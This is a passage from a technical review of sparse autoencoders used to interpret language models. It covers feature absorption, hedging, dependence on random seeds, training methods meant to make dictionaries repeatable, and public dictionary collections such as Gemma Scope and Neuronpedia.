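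One Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 entries and an L0 of 59, has an entry that seems to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score is 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of an entry's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of S-words on which it fires. But the entry did not fire on "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could name its first letter.

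Another entry, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main entry's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

Chanin and colleagues then removed each active entry in turn and measured the effect on the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" entry had an effect of more than 6, while every other entry had an effect well below 0.5. This doesn't prove absorption, because the model might need to recognise the word "short" before it can spell it. As a control, they took the probe's S direction out of the "short" entry and removed only what remained. This had no significant effect, so the model was evidently using the S component of the entry to name the letter.

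### How common the gaps are

A general feature can lose cases to ordinary splitting as well as to absorption, and Chanin and colleagues use sparse probing to tell the two apart. A k-sparse probe is a classifier that can use only k dictionary entries. If allowing one more entry raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that entry as part of a split. In one SAE, for example, one entry fired on words starting with a lowercase l and another on words starting with a capital L. Using both raised F1 by about 0.08, while each further entry added less than 0.01. They consider such splits fairly harmless because a researcher can easily find all the parts.

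They then look for words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but for which none of these main entries activate. A word counts as a case of absorption if one other entry has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and affects the model's answer more than any other entry does, by a margin of at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

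Absorption occurred in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. Rates were higher in the 65,000-entry Gemma Scope dictionaries than in the 16,000-entry ones, and higher at low L0, with no obvious pattern across layers. At low L0, the first-letter entries were usually right when they fired but missed many words. Raising L0 reduced absorption and helped them catch more words, but they also fired on many wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second, though it varied by letter, and no SAE matched the linear probes.

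These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure ignores partial absorption and cases in which several entries share the work. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point Gemma has moved the first-letter information from the word to the position where it gives its answer. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, replaced it with a graded score:

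absorption score = A / (A + M)

M is how much the main entries contribute to the probe's direction, and A is how much the absorbing entries contribute. In the toy example of partial absorption, the parent's own entry supplies 0.22 of the parent feature and the merged entry supplies 0.78, so the score is 0.78. The original measure would count no absorption there, because the parent's entry still fires. But the new score could overcount absorption, because at its default settings any active entry that overlaps positively with the probe can count as absorbing, even if the overlap is incidental.

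Karvonen and colleagues applied the score to seven SAE designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 entries. On Gemma 2 2B, absorption got worse with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. Absorption was lower at higher L0, and ReLU SAEs did worse than all the other designs. The two measures agree on the effects of width and L0, but both rely on first letters, and spelling may not be typical of what a language model represents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* left the absorption score out of its audit because the score diagnoses one specific fault, so the audit didn't measure how noisy the score is.

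Researchers also use the word absorption for a different effect, in which a general entry replaces the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this lowers the loss. They consider a family such as fruits, in which each member's direction is a shared direction of length one plus a part of its own with length α. Suppose k members are present at once, and each active entry costs λ. Separate entries reconstruct the activation exactly at a cost of kλ. A single entry for the shared direction costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k, so it is at least as cheap when

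λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.5 and three members present, the threshold for λ is 0.75. With only one member present, the specific entry gives a lower loss at every value of λ. The specific entry already contains the shared direction, so a separate general entry would add nothing. This is the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues found. A token is only one word at a time, so first-letter families favour a gap in the general entry, while families whose members often occur together favour a single general entry.

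Zhang and colleagues checked the threshold by training TopK SAEs on synthetic data. In 12 of 16 settings, the dictionaries switched between the two strategies within one step of the predicted number of active entries. In the other four, they kept a general entry alongside entries for what distinguishes each member, a combination that the choice between two strategies doesn't cover.

### Dictionaries that are too narrow

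Narrower dictionaries may reduce absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that they have a different fault. If an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, the entry for that feature also picks up part of the other. The paper calls this hedging, because the entry reconstructs both features imperfectly instead of reconstructing one well.

Suppose an SAE has a single entry, and a child feature is present in 20% of the activations that contain its parent. For simplicity, the encoder and decoder share the same direction and there is no constant offset. An entry that points exactly along the parent never reconstructs the child, so its average squared error is 0.20 on activations that contain the parent. The error is lowest, at 0.15, when the entry tilts towards the child so that its child component is 0.24 times its parent component. The trained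 SAE in the paper learned a ratio of about a quarter.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't correct the tilt, because the child never occurs without the parent, so tilting the entry doesn't make it fire more often. If the two features tend to exclude each other, the entry picks up a negative amount of the second feature instead, and a stronger penalty doesn't correct this either.

*Feature Hedging* measures hedging in language models by adding 64 entries to a trained SAE, then training both the enlarged SAE and the original on another 250 million tokens. If the old entries had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose the components that the new entries represent. The score is how far the old directions shift along the new ones, minus the shift along random directions. Absorption shouldn't affect this score, since it changes the encoder row of a general entry but not its decoder direction.

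On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 entries or fewer. It decreased as dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536 entries, the largest size tested. In a separate test, the experimenters added one entry to a dictionary of 8,192. The new entry learned to fire on stylesheet files in web pages. The old entry that lost the largest component in the new entry's direction fires on "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to such files.

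No dictionary size in these experiments avoids both faults. Nested designs don't escape the trade-off either, because their small inner dictionaries hedge more.

### One label, different extensions

Absorption is a problem for a shared vocabulary because it changes which inputs an entry fires on without changing the entry's label. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry for female names. If a larger dictionary gains an entry for "Lily", the general entry may come to mean "female names except Lily". Its label will probably still be "female names", because researchers write labels from the texts on which an entry fires most strongly, and those texts don't show where it fails to fire. Testing the label on random texts would seldom expose the gap, because few would contain "Lily".

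Adding entries to an SAE and retraining it can change the existing entries. Absorption can change what they detect, and hedging can change what they contribute to the reconstruction. Two researchers using dictionaries of different sizes could therefore both refer to "the feature for words that start with S" and disagree about whether it is active on a particular word.

The gaps matter most when someone takes an inactive entry as evidence that a feature is absent. *A is for Absorption* warns about entries meant to track bias or deception, since an alarm that relies on a general entry would miss any case that a specific entry had absorbed. Adding the specific entries to the alarm helps only if the researcher can find them, and the "short" entry could be hard to find by comparing entries with the probe, since its cosine similarity to the probe was just 0.12.

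Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma gave for a word by switching off the entry for the true letter and activating the entry for a different one. This worked completely on some words and not at all on others, and it worked better with the 16,000-entry dictionaries than with the 65,000-entry ones. Absorption would produce this pattern, because the entry for the specific word could still give the model the true letter.

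### Does absorption explain seed dependence?

Before their paper on random seeds, Paulo and Belrose published a post at EleutherAI that linked seed dependence to absorption. They reasoned that if several different absorptions give similar losses, two runs can end up with different ones and learn different features. They took the many frequently firing orphans as a sign of splitting or absorption but said they were still looking for better ways to measure it.

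Absorption alone doesn't make runs learn different features. In the toy model, the merged solution has the lowest loss, so every run should learn the same gap. For runs to differ, different solutions must have nearly equal loss. Suppose three specific words are equally common and a dictionary has room for only one of them. Two runs will then learn different words two-thirds of the time, and their general entries will have gaps in different places. The entries for those words will also have no counterpart in the other run, but this results from the shortage of entries and would happen even if the general entries had no gaps.

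In the January 2025 draft of their paper, Paulo and Belrose argued that absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence. If it were, changes that increase absorption should reduce agreement between seeds. The table compares the trends they cite and adds the choice of design.

| Change | Absorption | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wider dictionary | Rises | Usually falls |
| More active features (higher L0) | Falls | Falls |
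| Longer training | Rises, according to Paulo and Belrose | Rises |
| ReLU instead of TopK | Rises | Disputed |

Only the trend for width clearly fits absorption as the main cause. The trend for active features is good evidence against it, but the draft describes this trend confusingly. It says that absorption increases "when sparsity is decreased", which literally means that absorption rises as more features become active. That contradicts both *A is for Absorption* and SAEBench and would undermine the argument. The statement is correct only if "sparsity" means L0.

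The claim about training time is less secure. It is plausible because training lowers the loss, and absorption is one way to lower it. But Karvonen and colleagues say only that many of their scores improve quickly and then slowly during training, and they don't single out absorption as getting worse. The comparison of designs is also inconclusive. ReLU SAEs absorb the most, so if they are also more repeatable than TopK SAEs, which is still disputed, absorption is unlikely to be the main cause of differences between runs.

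These comparisons also combine results from different networks. The absorption trends come mainly from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Paulo and Belrose measured the effects of width, k and training time on an MLP in Pythia 160M, where Karvonen and colleagues report that absorption follows substantially different patterns. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, but they note that the existing measure may not work on MLPs.

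The geometry of absorption gives another reason to doubt that it creates many orphans. Absorption leaves the general entry's decoder direction unchanged and tilts its encoder row away from the specific feature. If the specific feature is five times as strong as the general one, roughly as with "short", a slight tilt silences the general entry and leaves its encoder row with a cosine of 0.98 to the original. If two runs each absorbed a different set of such features, all at right angles to one another, each set would need at least 11 features to bring the cosine between the two runs' encoder rows below 0.7. The decoder directions would still match perfectly. Absorption therefore doesn't predict the strong correlation that Paulo and Belrose found between encoder and decoder similarities, which meant that most of their orphans had no close match on either measure.

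Absorption is a better explanation for features that match in direction but fire on different inputs, such as some of the close matches in Li's image encoders that had different effects when removed. It would also explain why combining several features with fixed weights seldom repaired a failed match, because a specific entry that fills the gap in a general one also adds its own specific direction. To test this, researchers could take matched general entries from two runs, find the inputs on which only one fires, and check whether a more specific entry supplies the missing direction in the other run.

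## Training methods meant to make dictionaries repeatable

Several groups have changed how they train SAEs so that a second run gives the same dictionary as the first. Two runs may agree only because they started alike, which doesn't count as success. To test the archetypal SAEs of Fel and colleagues, Brzozowski and Chung distinguished such runs from runs that converge.

### Runs that start alike

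An ordinary SAE can point its decoder directions anywhere. An archetypal SAE builds each entry from a fixed list of points c₁ to cᵣ, usually the centres of clusters of activations:

dᵢ = wᵢ₁·c₁ + wᵢ₂·c₂ + … + wᵢᵣ·cᵣ

The weights are zero or positive and sum to 1, so every entry is a weighted average of the centres and lies in their convex hull, which for three centres is the triangle they form. A relaxed version lets each entry move up to a distance δ from this average. The constraint may have benefits besides stability, because each entry is a blend of representative activations and cannot grow arbitrarily long.

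In the published implementation, each entry starts with all its weight on one centre, and every run uses the same centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training begins.

Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start. The table gives the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching and the explained variance.

| Set-up | Agreement, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Agreement, Pythia 160M | Explained variance, Pythia 160M |
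|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random starts | 0.57 | 0.573 | 0.80 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 0.542 | 0.83 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.93 | 0.570 | 0.89 | 0.914 |

An ordinary SAE that started from the cluster centres agreed with its twin more than the archetypal SAE did, and it also reconstructed activations better. All the pairs with a shared start had an agreement of 1 before training, so training lowered their agreement, and it did so more for the archetypal pairs. The loss of explained variance on Pythia also fits with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which left archetypal SAEs out of its comparison because it couldn't get competitive reconstruction from them on text.

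The constraint does bring dictionaries from different runs somewhat closer together. When Brzozowski and Chung gave two archetypal SAEs random weights, so that their dictionaries started far apart, the average cosine distance between nearest neighbours fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs ended at 0.17. These tests cover only one layer of one language model and pictures of rabbits, with a single choice of settings, and longer training might change the ranking. Whether the constraint helps elsewhere remains open, but the tests do show that a shared start is enough to produce the kind of agreement Fel and colleagues reported.

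A shared start can still be a sensible convention, since anyone who wants to reproduce a dictionary can reuse its starting weights. But the resulting agreement reflects the convention and is little evidence about the network. The same is true of Mutual Feature Regularization, a 2024 method that trains SAEs side by side and penalises them for learning different features. Because the runs influence each other, their agreement isn't independent evidence. *Aligned Training* also points out that the method doubles the training budget.

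### Constraining the encoder and its weights

Other methods keep the starts independent and change what the SAE can learn or what its loss rewards. *Aligned Training*, by the same two researchers as the archetypal ablation, requires every encoder row wᵢ and its decoder direction dᵢ to satisfy

wᵢ · dᵢ = 1

If the dot product of an entry's encoder vector and its decoder vector dᵢ is 1, applying the encoder vector to an activation of exactly a·dᵢ gives a, the strength the decoder needs to rebuild the activation. In standard SAEs, these encoder-decoder products form two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. Entries with low products also tend to lack a counterpart in a larger SAE. The correlation between an entry's product and its similarity to its nearest counterpart was 0.65.

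To enforce the rule, training adjusts a free row zᵢ and shifts it along the decoder direction by whatever amount brings the product to 1:

wᵢ = zᵢ + dᵢ · (1 − zᵢ·dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²

Aligned training adds no settings to tune and very little computation. It is also less strict than making the encoder a copy of the decoder, which worsened reconstruction in the same experiments. Aligned ReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than standard ones at every dictionary size and sparsity tested on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. In dictionaries of about 4,000 entries, standard training left roughly 20% of features dead, while aligned training left almost none.

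On Gemma, aligned TopK dictionaries trained from different seeds were closer to each other throughout training than standard ones. The paper plots this improvement without stating its size. It attributes the improvement to alignment, which it says leaves seeds less free to reach different but equally valid dictionaries. That explanation is doubtful, because any decoder direction can be paired with an encoder row that gives a product of 1, so the alignment rule doesn't exclude any dictionary.

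The gain must then come from how training proceeds. Part of it could be due to fewer dead features, as may also be the case in the dispute over TopK. Scoring only the live features would show whether it is.

Weight regularization has the opposite effect on dead features. Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the size of the weights to the usual loss:

λ · (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

Their decoder directions have a fixed length of one, so the second term is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder. In TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the strictly shared fraction of live features. It also raised the fraction of live features with a close decoder neighbour in another run, from under 10% to about 50%. At k = 40, though, only about a tenth of the dictionary stayed live.

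Steering also seemed to improve. A language model judged that 13.0% of attempts to steer with a penalised SAE had the expected effect, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. These rates cover only features with a valid explanation, which included all 300 sampled without the penalty but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it. If the other 115 could not steer the model, the penalised SAE's rate over all 300 would be 8.0%, so most of the apparent gain may come from leaving them out.

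Changing the loss can also make dictionaries more repeatable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gave more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. This reduced the share of unstable features but made reconstruction worse, with a substantial drop in explained variance. The encoder improvement that made dictionaries almost identical on Nelson and colleagues' planted data did not increase agreement on Pythia.

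### One direction that many seeds divide differently

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces one source of seed dependence to massive activations, which are extremely large values that appear in a few dimensions and at a few tokens. In the middle layers of the ten language models studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component, largely because of these values.

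A TopK SAE can reconstruct this component exactly with one entry that points along it, or with two entries at 60 degrees on either side of it. If the two entries both have strength a, their sideways parts cancel and the rest adds up to a along the component. TopK doesn't penalise the larger total activation of the two-entry solution, so SAEs trained from different seeds learn different sets of entries.

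These partly aligned entries make up only about 1% of live features, but removing one upsets the cancellation and can badly damage the model's predictions. So they dominate rankings of features by importance. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

This seems to contradict the masking test on GPT-2, in which stable features mattered more than unstable ones. Preprocessing may explain the difference, because that experiment rescaled the activations before training. Delisle and Tan found that normalising GPT-2's activations almost stopped the first component from dominating the measure of reconstruction error. They also found that importance and recurrence were weakly positively correlated across the whole dictionary, so the reversal applies only to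 the top of the ranking.

Their main remedy is to subtract the first component from each activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back after reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features with a counterpart in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error in reconstructing the remainder also fell in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%. By default, their seeds changed the order of the data as well as the starting weights, which makes this a harder test than most.

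A small penalty on the strength of activations had a similar effect. In the example above, the single entry has strength a and the pair totals 2a, so the penalty favours the single entry. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 features rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and the error outside the first component changed by less than 1%. ReLU SAEs already have this penalty, and 95% to 100% of their top features recurred. This may be one reason some studies found ReLU dictionaries more repeatable than TopK ones.

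Neither result solves seed dependence in general. After subtracting the first component, only 44% to 68% of features in the whole dictionary had a counterpart, about the same as before. The subtraction mainly changes which features a researcher would select as important. Someone with an existing SAE can get much of that benefit without retraining by excluding features that point noticeably along the first component from the ranking. The 50 most important of the remaining features recurred at rates of 77.5% to 96%.

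### Ordered, nested and tree-structured dictionaries

The methods so far treat a dictionary as an unordered list. A Matryoshka SAE, introduced by Bussmann and colleagues in 2025, nests small dictionaries inside a larger one, so that the first few hundred entries must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, then the first thousand, and so on. The loss is a weighted sum over these prefixes:

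loss = Σ p_ℓ · ‖x − x̂_ℓ‖²

where x̂_ℓ is the reconstruction from the first ℓ entries and p_ℓ is the weight on that prefix.

The nesting discourages absorption. Suppose the entry for words that begin with S is in the inner dictionary and the entry for "short" is outside it. If the S entry didn't fire on "short", the inner reconstruction would lose the S direction, because the "short" entry isn't available to supply it. Consistent with this, Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increases only slightly with width in Matryoshka SAEs. The drawback is more hedging in the inner dictionaries.

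Entries within the same nested group can still swap places without changing the loss. Wang and colleagues prevent this in their ordered SAE by making every entry its own group, which gives each a definite rank. They give a proof that, under the spark condition, the dictionary with the lowest ordered loss contains exactly the true features, sorted by frequency.

A small example contradicts this result. Two features are 30 degrees apart, each has strength 1, they never occur together, and only one dictionary entry can be active at a time. The two prefixes have equal weight. When the second feature occurs, the correct dictionary has an error of 1 in the first prefix, which lacks the entry for that feature, and 0 in the full dictionary, for a loss of 0.5. Using the first entry for both features instead leaves an error of 0.25 in each prefix, for a loss of 0.25. The ordered loss is therefore lower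 for a dictionary that never uses the correct second entry. This is hedging again, and the proof does not cover it because it relies on the assumption that the early prefixes never conflict with the full reconstruction.

The ordered SAE still did well in one test with planted features. Its agreement between runs was 0.66, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary TopK SAE and 0.53 to 0.54 for two Matryoshka variants. Its reconstruction error was less than a third of the TopK SAE's. On a second planted dataset, it was about as consistent as the TopK SAE and reconstructed less accurately.

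Its results on language models are also mixed. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 entries on Gemma 2 2B, using nine seeds per design. The ordered SAEs learned their features in a similar order each time, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8, and their early entries were more repeatable than those of the Matryoshka SAEs. Over the whole dictionary, however, they agreed less across seeds than either Matryoshka variant. They also reconstructed slightly worse at the end of training, so the comparison uses checkpoints with similar losses. Ordered SAEs take more computation to train. They were compared only with Matryoshka SAEs, so the results don't show whether ordering improves on ordinary TopK for this model.

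Wang and colleagues also changed the training text, which few other studies of seed dependence do. When they trained one SAE for Pythia 70M on the Pile and another on Dolma, agreement was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower than between two SAEs trained on the same collection. But when both ordered SAEs started from the same seed, agreement over the full dictionary reached 0.8 despite the different texts. They suspect that the later entries barely move from where they start. If so, this agreement comes from the shared initialisation, as in the archetypal SAEs, rather than from convergence during training.

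Cao and colleagues turn the order into a tree. Their Tree SAE arranges its entries in layers and gives each entry below the top layer a parent. An entry can be active only if its parent is, so absorption cannot leave a parent inactive when its child is active. It can still occur between entries that the tree does not link.

The firing rule alone doesn't make a pair meaningful. One entry in a Tree SAE fired on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", and weakly on political words, so an entry for "Republican" and "Democrat" looked like its child. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's and child's decoder directions to resemble the direction of the child's concept, which they estimate with a linear probe. The training loss encourages this by making each layer reconstruct the activation together with the layers above it. The method also periodically moves dead children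 to parents that fire often or have poor reconstruction.

On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs with about 24,000 entries had less feature absorption than TopK SAEs and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than both. They had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs at about 6,000 entries and roughly the same amount at 49,000. Their main drawback is a large number of dead features. Cao and colleagues' main experiments vary the number of layers, the sparsity and the dictionary size, but not the seed. The tree could add a new way for runs to disagree, because training chooses the parents and two runs with similar entries might link them differently.

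### Pooling features from many runs

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* builds a new dictionary from the features that recur across SAE runs, without changing how each SAE is trained. The method goes through the SAEs one at a time and adds a feature to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every feature already in the pool is below 0.7. It then estimates how often each pooled feature reappears across the runs, selects the 16,384 most frequent, and trains the resulting SAE on about 2 million tokens.

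The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. SAEs built from the least recurrent features did much worse, worse even than an SAE trained from a random start on the same 2 million tokens. The most recurrent features also scored slightly higher on explanations (0.850 against 0.818) and on detecting a concept with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656). They did slightly worse on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, the two measures that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* had found unreliable.

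Choosing features because they recur guarantees a more repeatable dictionary at first, so the important result is that reconstruction barely got worse. Before the final training, the least repeatable of the selected features had reappearance probabilities of around 0.3, so the pool mainly replaced features that almost never recurred with moderately common ones. A modest number of source SAEs was enough, but each had trained on a billion tokens, so using even that many multiplies the training compute.

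Two laboratories that pooled their own runs might still get different dictionaries, because they would have to choose among many moderately common features. Researchers could test this directly by building two pools from separate sets of seeds and measuring how well they match. Pooling also can't correct errors that occur in every run. If the feature for S-words failed to activate on "short" in all 96 SAEs, the pooled version would have the same error.

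### Seeds, width and absorption

The table compares the methods by their experimental results. The last column shows whether a method gives any reason to expect less absorption as the dictionary grows.

| Method | Agreement between runs | Reconstruction | Independent starts | Less absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypal SAE | 0.80 to 0.83 on Pythia | Explained variance 0.94 to 0.76 | No | No |
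| Aligned training | Higher, by an unstated amount | Better | Yes | No |
| Weight penalty | Strictly shared live features from under 2% to 35% | Often competitive on benchmarks | Yes | No |
| Subtracting the first component | Top 50 much higher, whole dictionary little changed | Error on the rest falls by 1% to 34% | Yes | No |
| Ordered SAE | 0.57 to 0.66 on planted data, mixed on Gemma | Better on one planted dataset, slightly worse on Gemma | Yes | Possibly |
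| Matryoshka SAE | 0.57 to 0.53 or 0.54 on planted data | Slightly worse on planted data | Yes | Yes |
| Tree SAE | Not part of the main tests | Better than TopK | Not applicable | Yes |
| Pooled dictionary | Few unstable features | Nearly unchanged | Yes, for the source runs | No |

Nested designs have the best chance of reducing both absorption and disagreement between seeds. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, and HierarchicalTopK was more repeatable than ordinary TopK on GPT-2, with slightly worse reconstruction. But these are different designs, and none of the experiments here measured both absorption and agreement between seeds on the same dictionaries. Researchers who already train several seeds could do this with little extra work by computing the absorption score for each one.

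Even a design that succeeded at both would not make dictionaries of different sizes interchangeable. A nested SAE contains dictionaries of several sizes, but its designers have to choose those sizes, and a team that chose other sizes would get different groups.

### The case for reporting consistency

Song and colleagues want researchers to report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity, preferably broken down by how often features fire. They also call for standard tests with planted features. One of their arguments for reporting agreement is that reconstruction improves steadily as k grows, so researchers can't use it to choose k. Agreement falls when k is too small or too large, so they can use it to find a setting in between.

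Song and colleagues answer several objections. Even if perfect consistency is impossible, they argue, a decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable, and TopK SAEs already reach a consistency score of about 0.80. They accept that features from a single run are good enough for exploration, but not for claims about causes or safety. Some researchers would rather study circuits, the larger mechanisms built out of features, but Song and colleagues reply that a circuit is hard to verify if its components change from run to run. They also doubt that the field will fix the problem unprompted, since instability often goes unreported.

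A harder problem is that an SAE can raise its score by learning less. A dictionary containing only the few hundred most common features might recover them every time and score close to 1, while leaving out most of what the network represents. Jedryszek and Crook largely agree that their own method works this way, and suspect that an unpenalised SAE with about 1,500 entries would learn similar features. But the number of strictly shared features rose along with the percentage, so the penalised SAEs did more than discard the features that failed to match.

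Whether the weight penalty appears to make dictionaries more repeatable can depend on the score used. On images of handwritten digits, the penalty raised the strictly shared fraction of live features from 1.7% to 22.5% but lowered the mean maximum cosine over the whole dictionary from 0.48 to 0.39.

Ranking designs by how well their runs agree can also favour the wrong one when dictionaries are the same size. In the planted data of Wang and colleagues, runs of ordinary TopK agreed with each other more than runs of one Matryoshka variant did (0.57 against 0.54), but the Matryoshka variant matched the true features slightly better (0.50 against 0.48). Both differences are small.

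Given these problems, a useful report would give the count of shared features as well as the percentage, separate live features from dead ones, and state whether the runs differed in their starting weights, data order or text. It would also give the variance that the shared features explain on their own, to show whether a dictionary had become consistent by leaving things out. The pooled dictionary comes closest to passing that test, because it kept the same number of entries as an ordinary SAE and lost almost no explained variance.

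## Published dictionaries as a shared reference

Even if no training method produces the same dictionary twice, researchers can agree to use one that already exists. One group trains a dictionary and publishes its weights, and others cite its entries by number. Several laboratories have published dictionaries that people use this way.

### Public collections and numbered entries

Most later collections are modelled on Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open-weight Gemma 2 language models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million learned features in total, many of which they expect to overlap. Most of the SAEs come in several versions with different levels of sparsity, making over 2,000 SAEs in all. Training took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and each SAE was trained on between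 4 and 16 billion tokens.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* added dictionaries for both models. Google DeepMind followed with a collection for Gemma 3, documented in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The newest large collection is Alibaba Cloud's Qwen-Scope.

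| Collection | Models | Dictionary sizes | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | 16,384 to about 1 million | Over 400 SAEs |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 and 128,000 | 256 SAEs |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | 16,000 to about 1 million | Every layer and sublayer |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,768 for the 2B model | 14 sets of SAEs |

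Alibaba trained Qwen-Scope's SAEs on only 0.5 billion tokens, whereas every Gemma Scope SAE received at least 4 billion. Agreement between seeds keeps rising with longer training, so Qwen-Scope's features may depend more on the seed than Gemma Scope's do.

The public index for these collections is Neuronpedia, a website where people can search more than 50 million entries. Each entry has its own page with a permanent link. The page lists the texts on which the entry fires most strongly and the output tokens it promotes, and visitors can run the model on their own sentence to see whether the entry fires. A citation gives the model, the location within it and the feature number, as in "GPT-2 small, residual stream, layer 9, feature 21474", the example in Neuronpedia's launch post.

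The addresses are not always complete. For Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia lists a dictionary named "16-gemmascope-2-res-16k". The name specifies the layer, collection, site and size, but Gemma Scope 2 has several dictionaries of that size at that layer, with target L0 values from 10 to 150. Entry 500 of one may not resemble entry 500 of another, so a careful citation also has to include the target L0.

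The field also hasn't settled on one dictionary per model. Gemma Scope alone has residual-stream dictionaries of seven sizes at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia hosts collections for Llama 3.1 8B from both Fudan University and EleutherAI, and for GPT-2 small from both OpenAI and the researcher Joseph Bloom. It is also uncertain how well published dictionaries will be kept up. The Google DeepMind team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, and the Gemma 4 dictionaries on Neuronpedia come from an individual researcher, David Chanin.

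### What a frozen dictionary secures

Once the weights are public, others can easily check claims about a dictionary's features, even if those features depend on the seed. If someone reports that entry 21474 fires on a certain kind of sentence, anyone can load the same encoder row and test the claim. Labels only have to be written once, and others can correct them. The published file has to be the reference, because repeating the training recipe might not reproduce it. When Lieberum and colleagues trained many SAEs in parallel, faster and slower runs did not always receive the same data in the same order.

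Researchers can also use a fixed dictionary to measure how a model changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and examined the results with unmodified Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. As the paper points out, the SAEs did not change, so any difference in the entries' activity must come from the model. But the measurement covers only what the dictionary can express. If fine-tuning creates a direction with no entry of its own, that direction will appear as extra reconstruction error or as odd activity in neighbouring entries.

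A published dictionary can still be incomplete. When Leask and colleagues repeated their stitching test on two Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the 16,384-entry dictionary again lacked features that the 32,768-entry one had. Lieberum and colleagues write that SAEs "completely miss out on some features" that wider ones capture. They also list as an open problem whether SAEs learn spurious combinations of independent features, so there is no more reason to think a published entry is atomic than an unpublished one.

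A processor's instruction set specifies what the chip must do, whereas a published dictionary can only describe what a network already does. A chip that subtracts when given the manual's code for addition is defective, but if a dictionary doesn't match the network, the error is in the dictionary. The network computed the same activations before anyone trained the SAE, and it computes them whether the dictionary has 16,000 entries or a million. Its behaviour changes only if someone intervenes, for example by replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Researchers can agree on what "entry 500" refers to, but their agreement can't make the network use entry 500 as a unit.

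### One seed for every layer

Paulo and Belrose reported that every SAE in Gemma Scope used the same random seed. Each decoder started as random directions, and each encoder started as a copy of its decoder. If the seed fixed those directions, two SAEs of the same size on neighbouring layers of one model started with identical dictionaries, so entry 500 pointed the same way in both.

*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) introduced SAE Match, a method for following features from layer to layer in Gemma 2. The method first adjusts the weights of two SAEs for each feature's firing threshold, so that differences in scale do not distort the comparison. It then compares the weights, without needing any text, to find the best one-to-one pairing of features.

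Neighbouring layers of the residual stream hold similar activations, because each layer only adds to a running total. Two SAEs that start out identical because they share a seed, and train on similar activations, are likely to divide them up in similar ways. Some of the matches could therefore disappear if the two SAEs had different seeds. A feature for French text at layer 12 may well continue a feature for French text at layer 11, but the measured proportion of features that continue may be too high because of the shared seed.

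A simple check would be to count the matched pairs that have the same index in both dictionaries. With 16,384 entries and unrelated starting weights, we would expect about one such pair, so thousands would show the influence of the starting weights. Gemma Scope 2 also includes extra seeds for one combination of size and sparsity at four layers of each model, so researchers can study seed dependence by comparing runs without training anything.

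### Fine-tuned and pruned models

Companies usually turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations and instructions. A dictionary published for the base model would be more useful if it also worked on the chat model.

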